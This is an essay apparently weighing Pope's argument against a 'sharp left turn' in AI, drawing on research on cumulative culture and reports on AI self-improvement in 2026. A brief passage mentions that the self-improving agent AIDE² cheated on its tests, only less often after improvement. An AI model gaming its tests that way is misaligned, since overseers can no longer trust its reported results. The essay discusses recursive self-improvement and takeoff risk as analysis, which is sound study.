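Recent evidence clearly supports Kulveit's view that what an animal learns can outlive it. For a long time, the best defence of the older view, that animal learning dies with the animal, was the theory of the zone of latent solutions. *Do as I do* (University of St Andrews, 2024) explains that, according to this theory, apparent culture in great apes consists of skills each ape could have worked out alone. Seeing others might prompt an ape to try a skill, but the apes don't pass on know-how that could build up over time.

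Scimex's *Chimps can learn to solve puzzles by watching each other* describes an experiment by Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues on 66 chimpanzees in two groups. The researchers gave the chimpanzees a puzzle box that released food after three steps, and none opened it in three months. They then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned to open the box over the next three months. *Nature* published a similar study of bumblebees at the same time.

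The experiment shows one ingredient of cumulative culture, the ability to learn from others what one cannot invent. It does not show accumulation, since the researchers supplied the solution and no chimpanzee improved on it. Most of the chimpanzees did not learn it. In Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate*, Van Leeuwen says that this is only one study and that humans are much more inclined to copy others, even when the behaviour seems pointless.

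It is still a small real-life version of the 128-bit story. The box stayed shut until one animal knew the trick, and then the animals' existing ability to learn from others was enough to spread it. Wild chimpanzees seem to face the same obstacle. Scimex's *Chimpanzees need teachers to learn tool-use* reports a long field experiment in which Kathelijne Koops and colleagues gave one community stone tools for cracking nuts. The chimpanzees did not crack any, although a nearby community cracks nuts regularly.

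Some animal traditions also accumulate. Humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex over time (ASU News, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024), and chimpanzees have been using tools for thousands of years and perhaps millions. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman compare human culture with animal cultures and other forms of inheritance. They conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans, so neither is likely to explain human dominance. They propose that human culture is special because it is open-ended, meaning it can keep producing new variations without running into a limit.

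This result is awkward for Pope's original argument, but it fits a reply he gave to Kulveit. Pope argued that the animal channels are already full, so they give each generation only a fixed head start over what its genes alone would provide. Human culture carries more with each generation, so learning adds to the rate of progress as well as the starting point. This argument is better than the original because it is consistent with chimpanzees teaching, whales innovating and bees copying.

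Kulveit was not satisfied with this explanation because he thinks other species stop passing on more when the extra learning wouldn't be worth it to them, not when they run out of capacity. Pope has identified the cause if the human channel widened because a limit on capacity was lifted, but if something else made extra knowledge worth having, the wider channel is an effect and the cause is still unexplained. The open-endedness of human culture doesn't settle this, because researchers don't yet agree on how it arose. One possibility is that people can plan and remember longer sequences of actions with goals nested inside other goals. In that case the learner itself changed in an important way, which Pope's account says was unnecessary.

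### Mirror neurons

Kulveit argues that other primates had capacity to spare, so a lack of it cannot have held them back. The evidence Kulveit cites is mirror neurons, nerve cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another animal do the same. About 10 percent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain respond to hand actions in this way. Kulveit sees them as a high-capacity channel for copying a parent's behaviour.

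Mirror neurons give this conclusion little support. When a cell in a monkey's brain fires at the sight of a hand grasping a nut, the brain has matched something seen with something the monkey can already do. That doesn't show that a monkey can learn a new action by watching. Kulveit's 10 percent figure also has the same weakness as Pope's count of updates, because it measures how much brain tissue responds rather than how much knowledge passes between animals.

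It is also uncertain whether natural selection produced mirror neurons for copying. Cook and colleagues argue that these cells acquire their matching property through ordinary association, for example when an animal repeatedly sees its own hand while grasping. Behme (2014), in *The role of mirror neurons in language acquisition and evolution*, replies that this overlooks the possibility that genes specify how the neurons learn but not what they learn. Tramacere and Mafessoni, in *Action Perception Matching in Human Cultural Evolution*, favour an account of human cultural evolution in which biology and culture work together.

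Some researchers go further and argue that apes develop important brain structures for imitation only if they grow up among humans. If they are right, this would weaken Kulveit's claim about spare capacity in wild primates. But it would strengthen his warning about causes, because culture would create the brain's talent for copying, so finding that talent in modern children could not show what started the process. The puzzle box is much better evidence than mirror neurons that apes can receive more than they usually get.

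### What accumulated knowledge explains

Pope's account better explains why humans can do so much today. Many researchers explain human success by the cultural niche hypothesis, that people prosper by drawing on knowledge no individual could have worked out. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes how a population with fairly weak individual intelligence can arrive at adaptations beyond the reach of any single genius, if its members keep inventing and selecting ideas over many generations. Even paper clips and dinner forks reached their current forms through a series of inferior versions.

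The preparation of bitter manioc is harder to credit to individual intelligence. The root contains cyanide, and people make it edible by soaking and toasting it at length. Nobody can taste small amounts of cyanide, but they do serious harm over the years. A clever cook who tested the recipe by dropping a tedious step would therefore notice nothing wrong and slowly poison the family. The recipe survives because people follow it, and here individual reasoning would make the outcome worse.

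Laboratory experiments support the same conclusion. Researchers have asked chains of participants to make paper aeroplanes, baskets and hand-axes, with each person learning from those before. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews this work and finds that products are more likely to improve along the chain when people can teach or talk, and when groups are larger or partly connected. Products can improve even when participants do not understand why a change helps, if they copy the more successful solutions.

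These results make the Moon landings poor evidence that a single mind can suddenly leap into new fields. The engineers had inherited centuries of mathematics and metalworking. The results are weaker evidence about how culture began to accumulate, because all the participants had modern brains and years of schooling, and already knew how to talk and to learn from strangers. Such experiments can show that culture accumulates among people like these, but not that giving an earlier species the same channel would have had the same effect.

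### When did culture begin to accumulate?

If culture caused the human rise, the date at which it began to accumulate should help to identify the trigger. Stone tools are the best record, because they survive and their makers left traces of the order of work. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the procedural units, or distinct steps, that toolmakers needed at different times. They compared the counts with a baseline for what toolmakers could manage without accumulated know-how. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the results:

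| Period | Steps needed to make a tool |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6, within the baseline |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7, slightly above it at most |
| After about 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

Paige and Perreault conclude that humans' ancestors were relying on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* uses different evidence and places the earliest signs of cumulative culture in a similar period, between roughly 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. Experiments with living people suggest that many tools from this period would be hard or impossible to learn to make alone or just by watching. These tools include stone-pointed spears, whose makers had to prepare several parts and join them with adhesive.

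People made stone tools for more than two million years before that, and researchers dispute whether they copied the know-how or kept reinventing it. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examined dated African sites of the Oldowan, the earliest widespread tool tradition, and found no gap long enough to suggest that people ever lost the skill. But an unbroken record could also mean that each generation could work out the technique for itself. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* takes roughly that view, arguing that early toolmaking lay within the toolmakers' zone of latent solutions, the range of techniques that individuals can work out without copying.

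The number of steps is also a debatable measure. *Complexity and technological evolution* questions the common assumption that cumulative culture makes technology more complex, and finds that the studies usually cited for it do not show this. An improvement can make a tool simpler. Counting the steps in making stone tools leaves out what people knew about plants, animals, fire and each other.

Even with these doubts, the record counts against taking Pope's arithmetic literally. At 126,000 times the pace of natural selection, 20,000 years of culture would equal about 2.5 billion years of genetic evolution. If accumulation began 600,000 years ago, there have been thirty such periods, yet people did not begin to farm until about 12,000 years ago. Either far less than one part in 10,000 of their learning survived, or most of what brains learn does not accumulate. People seem to have gained the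 speed advantage gradually, as they found better ways to store and share what they knew. An overhang that takes hundreds of thousands of years to use up is also a weak model for a sudden turn, which supports Pope's broader case even though it undermines his estimate.

One commenter on Kulveit's post replied that Neanderthal stone tools stayed functionally the same for about 500,000 years while those of our own species kept improving, and inferred that our species had a vastly larger capacity for passing on knowledge. The commenter gives no source for the 500,000-year standstill. And if cumulative culture began about 600,000 years ago, it may be older than the split between Neanderthals and modern humans, in which case Neanderthals would have inherited it too. A standstill in their tools would then show that a species can have cumulative culture without its capabilities taking off.

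### Brains, groups and language

Pope separates the growth of brains from the growth of culture and attributes the jump in human capability almost entirely to culture. Several researchers think the two drove each other. Brains in the human line more than tripled in size over the last few million years. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) propose that natural selection favoured bigger brains because they could store and manage more information, including information learned from others. More knowledge in the group makes a large brain more useful, and larger brains let the group hold more knowledge. In their model, this feedback can become a runaway process, but only under narrow conditions.

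Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, found a similar feedback in computer simulations of a social species whose members occasionally invent useful but mentally demanding behaviours. Runaway coevolution was more likely when some of these behaviours helped the individual and others helped the group. The simulations show that the mechanism can work, but not that it operated in human evolution. If it did, brains and culture developed together, rather than culture suddenly becoming available to an unchanged brain. Pope's smooth curve for brains might still be right, but its slope would depend partly on culture.

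Other proposals put a different change first. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) start with the way of life of hunter-gatherers, who share food, divide labour, live with unrelated people and move between camps. They argue that this created a network of groups in which teaching, innovation and accurate copying became useful, and that the mental abilities for culture evolved as adaptations to it. On this view, Kulveit is right that something made extra learning worthwhile.

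In reply to Kulveit, Jacob Cannell, who rejects the sharp left turn for other reasons, accepts that many species pass something on. But he says what matters is whether a group transmits enough new knowledge about the world to replace what it loses when its members die. He thinks only symbolic language can carry enough general knowledge to do this. This break-even point explains why small improvements could have had a large effect. If a group gains 99 useful facts for every 100 it loses, its stock shrinks, but if it gains 101, its stock grows without limit as long as the rates hold.

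Kulveit replied that if language was the critical step, it was a different type of change from widening a channel. He compares it to a telephone line, whose wires can carry far more than a voice call uses, so plugging in a modem at each end greatly increases the flow without changing the wires. People have taught apes some sign language, so ape brains seem able to make some use of symbols, and he thinks a group of wild apes with that knowledge might well keep it and benefit. How far apes can master a language is controversial, but his example depends only on a modest ability. It shows that Cannell's answer defends Pope's account but also changes it, because the overhang would then be in the brain's unused ability to handle language as well as in its lost learning.

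Research on why cumulative culture is rare may answer Kulveit's suspicion about a large gain that no other species obtained. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes work by Denton and colleagues suggesting that several barriers hinder accumulation. One barrier could be the effort of learning. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* models how each generation has to put more effort into acquiring a growing stock of knowledge, which limits how far the stock can grow. Another may be the learners' own ability. In the model in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, learning from others takes hold only among agents of intermediate ability, because agents with too little ability give off no signals worth copying and agents with plenty don't need to copy.

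So a species can miss a large gain because it would have to overcome several obstacles together, and overcoming any one of them alone brings no benefit. This weakens Kulveit's argument that the gain could not have existed. But it doesn't rescue Pope's claim that there is nothing left to explain once you know that an animal's learning dies with it, because the obstacles also need explaining.

### How much of the IF is true

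The claim that culture made humans so capable is true in a limited sense. Human abilities depend on knowledge that builds up across generations, so using rocketry to show what a lone general intelligence can do leaves out most of the cause. But to show that AI training lacks the mechanism, Pope also has to know what started it. The candidates include a wider channel for passing on knowledge, a new evolutionary search, language, a change in social life and feedback between brains and culture, and some of these could have worked together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on cumulative culture still treats as open questions which mental abilities cumulative culture requires and whether it is unique to humans.

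Without the IF, Pope's conclusion that people should stop mentioning evolution does not follow. That helps Soares little, because not knowing why humans took off gives us no reason to expect an AI to do the same. Whatever caused the human takeoff would have to be able to work in an AI too, and Soares doesn't say what the cause was.

There may also be a second jump to explain. A commenter on Pope's essay accepted his account of how humans pulled away from other hominins, but pointed out that farming societies later pulled away from other human groups just as dramatically. By then everyone had modern brains and rich cultures, so people can't have only just begun to pass on learning that used to be lost. A commenter on Kulveit's post added that people developed agriculture independently in six places within a few thousand years, which looks like too much of a coincidence for lucky discoveries.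 The second jump could reflect something general about what happens when enough capable minds pool enough knowledge, and the commenter on Pope's essay thinks this would justify worrying about similar jumps in AI. But the climate became warmer and more stable at the end of the last ice age, shortly before farming began. If that made farming possible everywhere at about the same time, the second jump is much weaker evidence about minds.

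## If culture was the cause, could AI go through something similar?

Even if Pope is right that culture caused the human lead over other apes, his conclusion also requires that AI training lack anything comparable and that human history be worthless as evidence about AI once we know what caused that lead. On the first point, Pope thinks developers have in effect already been through the human transition, because they waste too little compute to leave a large overhang.

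### What the passing on of ideas leaves out

Steven Byrnes replies in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that Pope describes only part of what made culture powerful. Byrnes divides progress into generation (people come up with ideas and spread them), selection (they keep the ones that seem true or useful) and open-ended accumulation (they build new ideas on the ones they kept). Evolution has the same three parts, with genetic variants in place of ideas.

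Byrnes reads Pope's argument as a claim about generation, and does not dispute that language models (AI systems that learn by predicting text) are closer to humans than to other animals in this respect. He says that an AI with only this ability can keep up with human knowledge and add a little to it, as long as people sort the good ideas from the bad. Without them, nonsense accumulates too, such as the misleading AI-generated images in search results. An AI that could also sort ideas and build on the good ones might advance as far beyond present knowledge as we have advanced beyond that of ancient Egypt.

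His main example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out with more and better mathematics than they went in with, and they retain it, even though they had only more time and no new data.

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, also got better the longer it ran. Its built-in chess simulator could detect checkmate, which gave it an unlimited supply of games with correct results to learn from. Developers can do the same for mathematics with Lean, a program that checks whether a formal proof is valid. An AI searches for proofs, Lean accepts or rejects them, and the AI learns from the results.

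Human mathematicians built their subject without any such checker, relying on a sense of which ideas were plausible and fitted together. Byrnes points out that people use the same sense in law, military strategy and business, where no program can check the answer. AI-produced mathematics is therefore ambiguous evidence, because an AI could produce many correct new theorems by relying on Lean for all the judging, and we would learn nothing about its judgment elsewhere. An AI would provide stronger evidence if it chose which questions were worth asking, worked out useful new concepts without a checker, and improved at both. In January 2025, Byrnes did not think that an AI proof of a long-standing conjecture would settle the matter.

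### How a system can teach itself

Pope has his own account of how AI could learn without new human data. A developer trains a model, has it attempt a task many times, scores the attempts, trains the next version on those that scored well, and repeats the cycle. According to Pope, this works only if the system is better at telling its good attempts from its bad ones than it is at producing good ones.

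For example, suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten. A perfect judge would reject every wrong answer, so the next version would train only on right ones. A weaker judge might accept nine in ten right answers and one in ten wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it would accept 9 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so half of the new training set would be correct, up from one in ten. But if a judge accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the training set would still be only one-tenth correct, and the next version would learn nothing about which answers were right.

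Pope expects the cycle to stall in most fields because the scores eventually stop reflecting real quality. He regards chess and formal mathematics as extreme cases. He says the world would look extremely different if we had a reliable and easy test for which of two scientific theories or military strategies was better.

Byrnes thinks this undervalues human judgment, which can improve without anyone supplying the right answers. People who spend years on mathematics get better at seeing which ideas are promising. He also rejects Pope's view that an AI's progress in a field would depend mainly on gathering new data from it. He thinks inquiry needs outside evidence, but that judgment drives and directs it. Some scientists have made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, and in his own field, neuroscience, the data he needs is often in published papers that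 nobody has analysed well.

Byrnes imagines a cynic replying that moral philosophy, economics and other fields without clear tests are the ones that make little progress. He thinks there is something to this but that it is overstated. He also says his argument doesn't need judgment to work alone, since an AI could get its selection from experiments, judgment or both. But if AI has to rely mostly on experiments, Pope's bottleneck would still limit how fast it could progress, though not how far it could eventually go.

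A commenter on Pope's essay gave an example of how such a limit could reduce an AI's advantage. Suppose an AI takes an hour to design an experiment with a 75 percent chance of success, while a human expert takes a week and has a 50 percent chance. Each experiment is a training run that takes three weeks. The AI then has a 75 percent chance of success about every 21 days and the human has a 50 percent chance every 28 days, so the AI is only twice as productive, although it designs experiments far faster.

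People also disagreed in that thread about whether self-directed learning would arrive abruptly. Byrnes thought it could, because AlphaZero was one of the first systems of its kind to work at all and became superhuman within days, and because a better way of learning would help in every field at once. Another commenter saw no reason to expect a bigger leap than from any other technical advance. The commenter argued that learning from human text was more efficient at the time, so developers would add self-directed learning gradually as it became worth the compute. Byrnes replied that a researcher who spends a week following up whatever seems promising will clearly produce more than one who spends it reading papers in random order at exactly one second per word. The commenter agreed about people, but said that this doesn't show how to get the most out of current AI. AlphaZero's speed is also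 weaker evidence than it looks, because chess has a perfect judge and most fields don't.

### Pope's two routes to a fast takeoff

Pope does think that AI might improve very quickly, in either of two ways. AI systems could do AI research, and progress might speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. Or an AI could seek out the data it needs for a particular skill. For example, it might get better at bioengineering by collecting and analysing biological data in a very fast cycle.

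He expects both routes to produce smaller jumps than culture did, since neither would suddenly introduce a learning process orders of magnitude faster than the one before it. He also expects each gain to stay close to the data that produced it. Because developers can already study early versions of both, he thinks they would have a chance to find problems by experiment.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Pope in 2023 that both routes look very much like culture. AI systems that work out how to train better AI systems resemble people who work out how to teach others, and AI systems that gather training data resemble people who prepare lessons and books for their children. By Pope's own account, this kind of teaching gave humans their sharp left turn. Mowshowitz also asked why the jump should have to be a billionfold before anyone worries. He thought an AI as good as a human researcher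 could speed up research by orders of magnitude just by running faster than a person and in many copies.

Pope accepted only part of the comparison. He rated the resemblance to culture as low for AI research, because human brains hardly changed while culture developed rapidly and nobody could redesign them. He rated it as moderate for data gathering. He also argued that forecasters should work out the causes in each case and check whether any shared cause plays the same role in both, instead of measuring resemblance. That is sound advice, but it doesn't answer Mowshowitz's point about speed, which depends on how fast computers run and how easily people can copy software. The commenter's three-week training run is a better answer to that point.

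Pope's compute calculation may also leave out an AI overhang. Another commenter on his essay suggested that once an AI understands things deeply enough to tell good material from bad and plan its own studies, everything people have written will suddenly become much more useful to it. Early humans had to build their culture slowly, but an AI that crossed this threshold would already have all of ours to learn from. The commenter offered this as an intuition, based on how small differences in curiosity and judgment between schoolchildren grow large by adulthood, and nobody has shown that AI has such a threshold.

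### AI research by AI in late 2026

Byrnes reviewed the debate in January 2025 and judged that no publicly available model could do all three parts of progress to any significant degree, though he left open the possibility that unreleased models were starting to. The models he was describing are now nearly two years old.

Byrnes distinguishes open-ended learning from AI systems doing AI research, so evidence about one may not apply to the other. Open-ended learning took humans from stone tools to nuclear weapons with brains much the same as those of people 100,000 years ago. The human counterpart of AI systems building better AI systems would be early humans breeding cleverer descendants, which they did not do. An AI could therefore greatly help AI research without being able to learn as a civilisation does, or vice versa. Either ability could produce a takeoff, but only open-ended learning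 closely resembles culture.

The most detailed public figures on AI research come from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in its November edition, gives estimates of how often the company's AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work on a computer) finish research tasks without human help:

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
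| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded in 79 percent of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 35 percent of assignments to launch one and 25 percent of assignments to write the code that runs finished models for users.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from a change in which tasks researchers delegate. If people learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, the success rate rises even when the agents stay the same. OpenAI also made these estimates about its own products. Still, 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

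The agents are weakest at selection. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says that they struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. It also says that OpenAI's measures of increased research activity do not by themselves establish faster scientific progress. In September, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention, according to Fortune (2026).

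OpenAI also asked its researchers who had the main ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, they credited people with every idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, Infobae reports that some pretraining researchers, who work on the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, Codex. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on the later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

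This is a small group describing its own work, and people may remember their own contributions more readily than a program's. But it suggests that generation is well under way and that people still do most of the selection. One researcher told the company he had no confidence that the human lead in ideas would last long. OpenAI plans for that lead to shrink. In an earlier post, from September, it set a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

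### Gains that last

A system can accumulate knowledge only if it keeps what it learns. In January 2025 Byrnes pointed out that a language model could notice a mistake during a conversation, but only developers could make the correction permanent, by training the model again. A person who corrects a mistaken belief still remembers the correction the next day, and a scientific community removes errors from its textbooks.

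Some agents can now keep improvements, mostly outside the model itself. *递归自我改进* ("Recursive Self-Improvement", 2026), a survey of the field from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes agents that change their own tools, stored memories and working procedures, and pass the changes on to later rounds. One agent, AIDE², ran unattended for eight days and found seven improvements. Another, ELITE, raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, from 60.0 to 85.6 percent without any change to the underlying model. This is a real kind of accumulation, and human culture also stores much of its knowledge outside brains.

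But the designers still decide what counts as an improvement. An earlier survey, Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), says that the goals, the tests and the permission to grade always come from outside the system. AIDE²'s gains carried over to tasks it had not seen, and it cheated on its tests less often, but nobody has shown that the improved AIDE² is better at designing the next improvement. Human culture did get better at improving itself, through writing, schools and scientific method, so the lack of this evidence matters more than any of the scores.

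Wen's survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), is a little more positive. It finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, have improved how they produce later ones. It finds no evidence of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

Other researchers have gone further and let a model alter its own weights, the parameters that store what it has learned. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues at six American universities. They gave a model access to its own 27 billion weights, along with a set of graded maths problems and a workspace without the usual training tools. In each session the model could test an edited version in up to 20 runs before submitting or withdrawing the edit. The best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 percent on 490 problems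 it had never seen.

Three of eight sessions ended in a submitted edit and five in a withdrawal, and three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. Graded problems showed whether an edit helped, much as the checkmate test showed whether AlphaZero had won. As of late November nobody appeared to have replicated the work. It shows a model making useful permanent changes to itself in a field where right answers are available, but it doesn't show those changes accumulating, because every session began again from the original weights. Huxiu's November survey describes eight rounds of continuous improvement, which makes the result sound more cumulative than this account does.

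The need to check changes is a further obstacle, which fits Pope's point about judgment. Huxiu reports that in work on what researchers call the "RSI tax" (for recursive self-improvement), verifying changes took between 74.8 and 93.6 percent of the cost. If a system has to spend most of its effort checking whether its ideas are good, producing ideas faster will not help it much.

### Does the loop keep itself going?

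Better AI can help to make still better AI, but the loop might fade out, as a push on a swing does. Suppose that each unit of progress enables AI to contribute r further units that people would not have made without it. Those r units enable r² more, and so on, which gives a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. If r is 0.5, the loop doubles the original progress and then dies away. If r is 0.9, it multiplies the progress by ten. At 1 or above, the total grows without limit until something changes r. The easiest improvements may run out first, which would push r down, while better research by AI would push it up.

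METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has made the most direct estimate of how much AI contributes to AI progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks studying confidential research, interviews and the performance of unreleased models at the AI developer Anthropic. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR found that the abilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It attributed about 80 percent of this acceleration to AI, though it called the figure uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

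If the 80 percent refers to the extra speed, then AI supplied 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, times the old pace, which is a bit more than a third of the current pace of 1.9. That is a large share, but r depends on how much more AI will contribute after the next improvement, not on how much it contributes now. METR found no conclusive sign of an obstacle that would slow progress over the following year. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own at the essential stages of training.

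Other measures also show acceleration, but less of it. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that OpenAI's version of the research group Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is about 17 percent faster, far less than 1.9 times. The two findings cover different companies and use different measures, so they don't contradict each other, but they show how much the apparent acceleration depends on the choice of measure.

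OpenAI has also published figures on how well its models predict text, measured before the later stages of training. They show little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then rapid improvement up to GPT-6.2. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, takes this as further evidence of acceleration. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the measurement may have produced this pattern, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show how much of the improvement is due to AI.

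The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 that AI agents write code, run experiments and in some projects test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge the results. AISI is uncertain how fast this process will go, and sees reasons why progress could either slow down or speed up.

Pope's claim that AI training lacks the mechanism was fair for the systems of 2023, but it is becoming harder to defend. Agents now keep some of their gains and do a sizeable part of the work of improving AI. They do not yet judge ideas well enough, or build on their own results for long enough, to match human culture. Pope could reply that any such takeoff would come from feedback loops he named himself, and that forecasters should study those directly.

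### Does the human case count for nothing?

That reply brings in the last step of Pope's conclusion, that evolution should not inform forecasts of AI if AI lacks the mechanism behind the human case. Mowshowitz objected that this standard would rule out almost every argument from precedent, since the causes in two cases are never exactly alike. Pope answered that most pairs of facts really do provide no evidence about each other, just as the pattern of dust on his pillow is no guide to North Korea's nuclear programme.

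In his better argument, Mowshowitz asks us to imagine that civilisation had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, and that people had consciously tried to spread their genes. He thinks it would be crazy not to become less worried about AI after learning this. But if that history would have lowered our estimate of the danger, the actual history must raise it, because our estimate before learning which history happened has to be the average of what we would believe in each case, weighted by how likely each case is.

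This reasoning is valid, but it shows only the direction of the change, not its size. Pope replied that Mowshowitz's imaginary world is close to impossible and would contradict nearly all his own models of how learning processes gain abilities. Suppose someone puts the chance of a sharp left turn at 30 percent and would drop to 10 percent in Mowshowitz's world. If she was already 99 percent sure that history would go as it did, learning that it did raises her estimate only to 30.2 percent, since 0.99 × 30.2 + 0.01 × 10 is about 30. If she had thought the two histories equally likely, her estimate would rise to 50 percent. The disagreement is therefore about how surprising human history was, and Mowshowitz came close to saying this. He accepted that if evolution's path was sufficiently inevitable, people should discuss whatever made it inevitable instead of citing the path. He added that most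 people don't find those causes obvious until they have seen the result.

Few people can be 99 percent sure of this, given how little anyone knows about what started cumulative culture. A second calculation shows what less certainty does. All its numbers are invented. Someone again starts with a 30 percent chance that AI will go through a sharp left turn, which is odds of 3 to 7. If the human case is relevant to AI, she thinks it is three times as likely in a world where AI will take such a turn as in one where it won't. That makes the odds 9 to 7, or about 56 percent. If culture fully explains the human case in a way that doesn't carry over to AI, the ratio is 1 and she stays at 30 percent. She is 70 percent confident in the culture account, so her overall estimate is

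0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 56.25% = 21% + 16.9% ≈ 38%

Her answer depends on her confidence in the culture account as follows:

| Confidence in the culture account | Chance of a sharp left turn |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 95% | 31% |
| 70% | 38% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 0% | 56% |

Pope's conclusion corresponds to the top row. It is exactly right only for someone certain of the culture account, though it is nearly right for someone with very little doubt. The 70 percent must also be her confidence after studying human history, since otherwise that history would have to change the figure too.

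The calculation assumes independence, meaning that before she takes the human case into account, a sharp left turn in AI is equally likely whether or not the culture account is true. People on both sides could reject this. Someone who agrees with Pope might say that if culture was the cause, AI has already had its share of the benefit and a turn is less likely. If she gives a turn a 20 percent chance in that case, she must give it about 53 percent in the other to keep her overall starting point of 30 percent, and the answer becomes 37 percent. Someone who thinks AI is about to acquire a culture of its own would say a turn is more likely if culture was the cause. With 40 percent if the culture account is true and about 7 percent if it is false, the answer is 33 percent. However the two are related, taking human history into account can raise her estimate by no more than about eight percentage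 points with these numbers.

The ratio of 1 is more open to dispute, because it depends on the assumption that if culture caused the human rise, that rise tells us nothing about AI. If culture mattered because people could generate ideas, select among them and build on the results, an AI might learn to do that too. Someone certain that culture was the cause could then still count the human case as evidence. Byrnes would not use evolution to argue this, since he agrees with Pope that it differs too much from AI training to teach detailed lessons. He uses an invented story about a designer named Ev instead.

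## Did human desires really part from evolution's objective?

The argument over culture is about what made humans capable, not what they want. Claim 2, that alignment does not follow when capabilities spread, draws on the idea that people learned what genetic fitness is and kept wanting other things. Some critics deny that people have drifted far from fitness. Others accept the drift but think developers can learn little from it.

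### Offers that a fitness maximizer would accept

Soares defended the claim in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), after some people disputed it. He thinks they conflate two claims. The weak claim is that humans do not literally optimize for genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. The strong claim is that if an AI cared about goodness the way we care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He hopes the weak claim is uncontroversial and admits that the strong one is more debatable.

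Soares supports the weak claim with imaginary offers. In one, your enjoyment of scenery and paintings is replaced with a module that calculates where to settle. It would still lead you to safe places with plenty of food, and it would see further ahead than your feelings do. If losing your taste for art would make you less attractive to mates, the deal includes an adjustment that exactly cancels the loss. Soares would refuse. In a harsher offer, you die now, and your atoms are made into whatever would spread your genes most effectively. A creature that cared only about fitness would consider this close to the best possible offer.

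Refusing doesn't prove much by itself, because turning down strangers who want to alter your brain is also a good way to spread your genes. Soares therefore looks at your reasons for refusing. If you want to keep your love of scenery and aren't thinking about how many relatives you will have, he argues, fitness is not your goal. He concedes that no small change to human psychology would greatly raise a person's fitness, since selection would probably have found it already.

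Researchers on behaviour reached a similar view decades ago. According to a commenter on Soares's post, biologists before the 1980s often modelled animals as if they maximized fitness, but treated this as a simplification. In the late 1980s Leda Cosmides and John Tooby replaced this model with one in which animals have specialised adaptations that respond to things that usually went along with fitness, such as food, mates and kin. An older essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, gives the example of our taste buds, which suited a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, and which we now use on cheap chocolate.

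### Contraception and sperm banks

People's behavior is better evidence than their answers to an imaginary surgeon. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, commenting on Kaj Sotala's essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), points out that some sperm donors have hundreds of children, and that nothing sets them apart except an unusual urge to have them. A man with a typical family is therefore forgoing a more than hundredfold increase in fitness. Another commenter estimates that donating over the internet costs about $125 a time, with roughly a 10 percent chance of pregnancy per cycle, or around $1,250 per pregnancy. The recipient often covers the shipping, which is most of the cost.

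Sperm banks have to pay men to donate, as Soares and Yudkowsky note in the supplement to their book. If men wanted to spread their genes above all else, they would bid against one another for the chance to donate.

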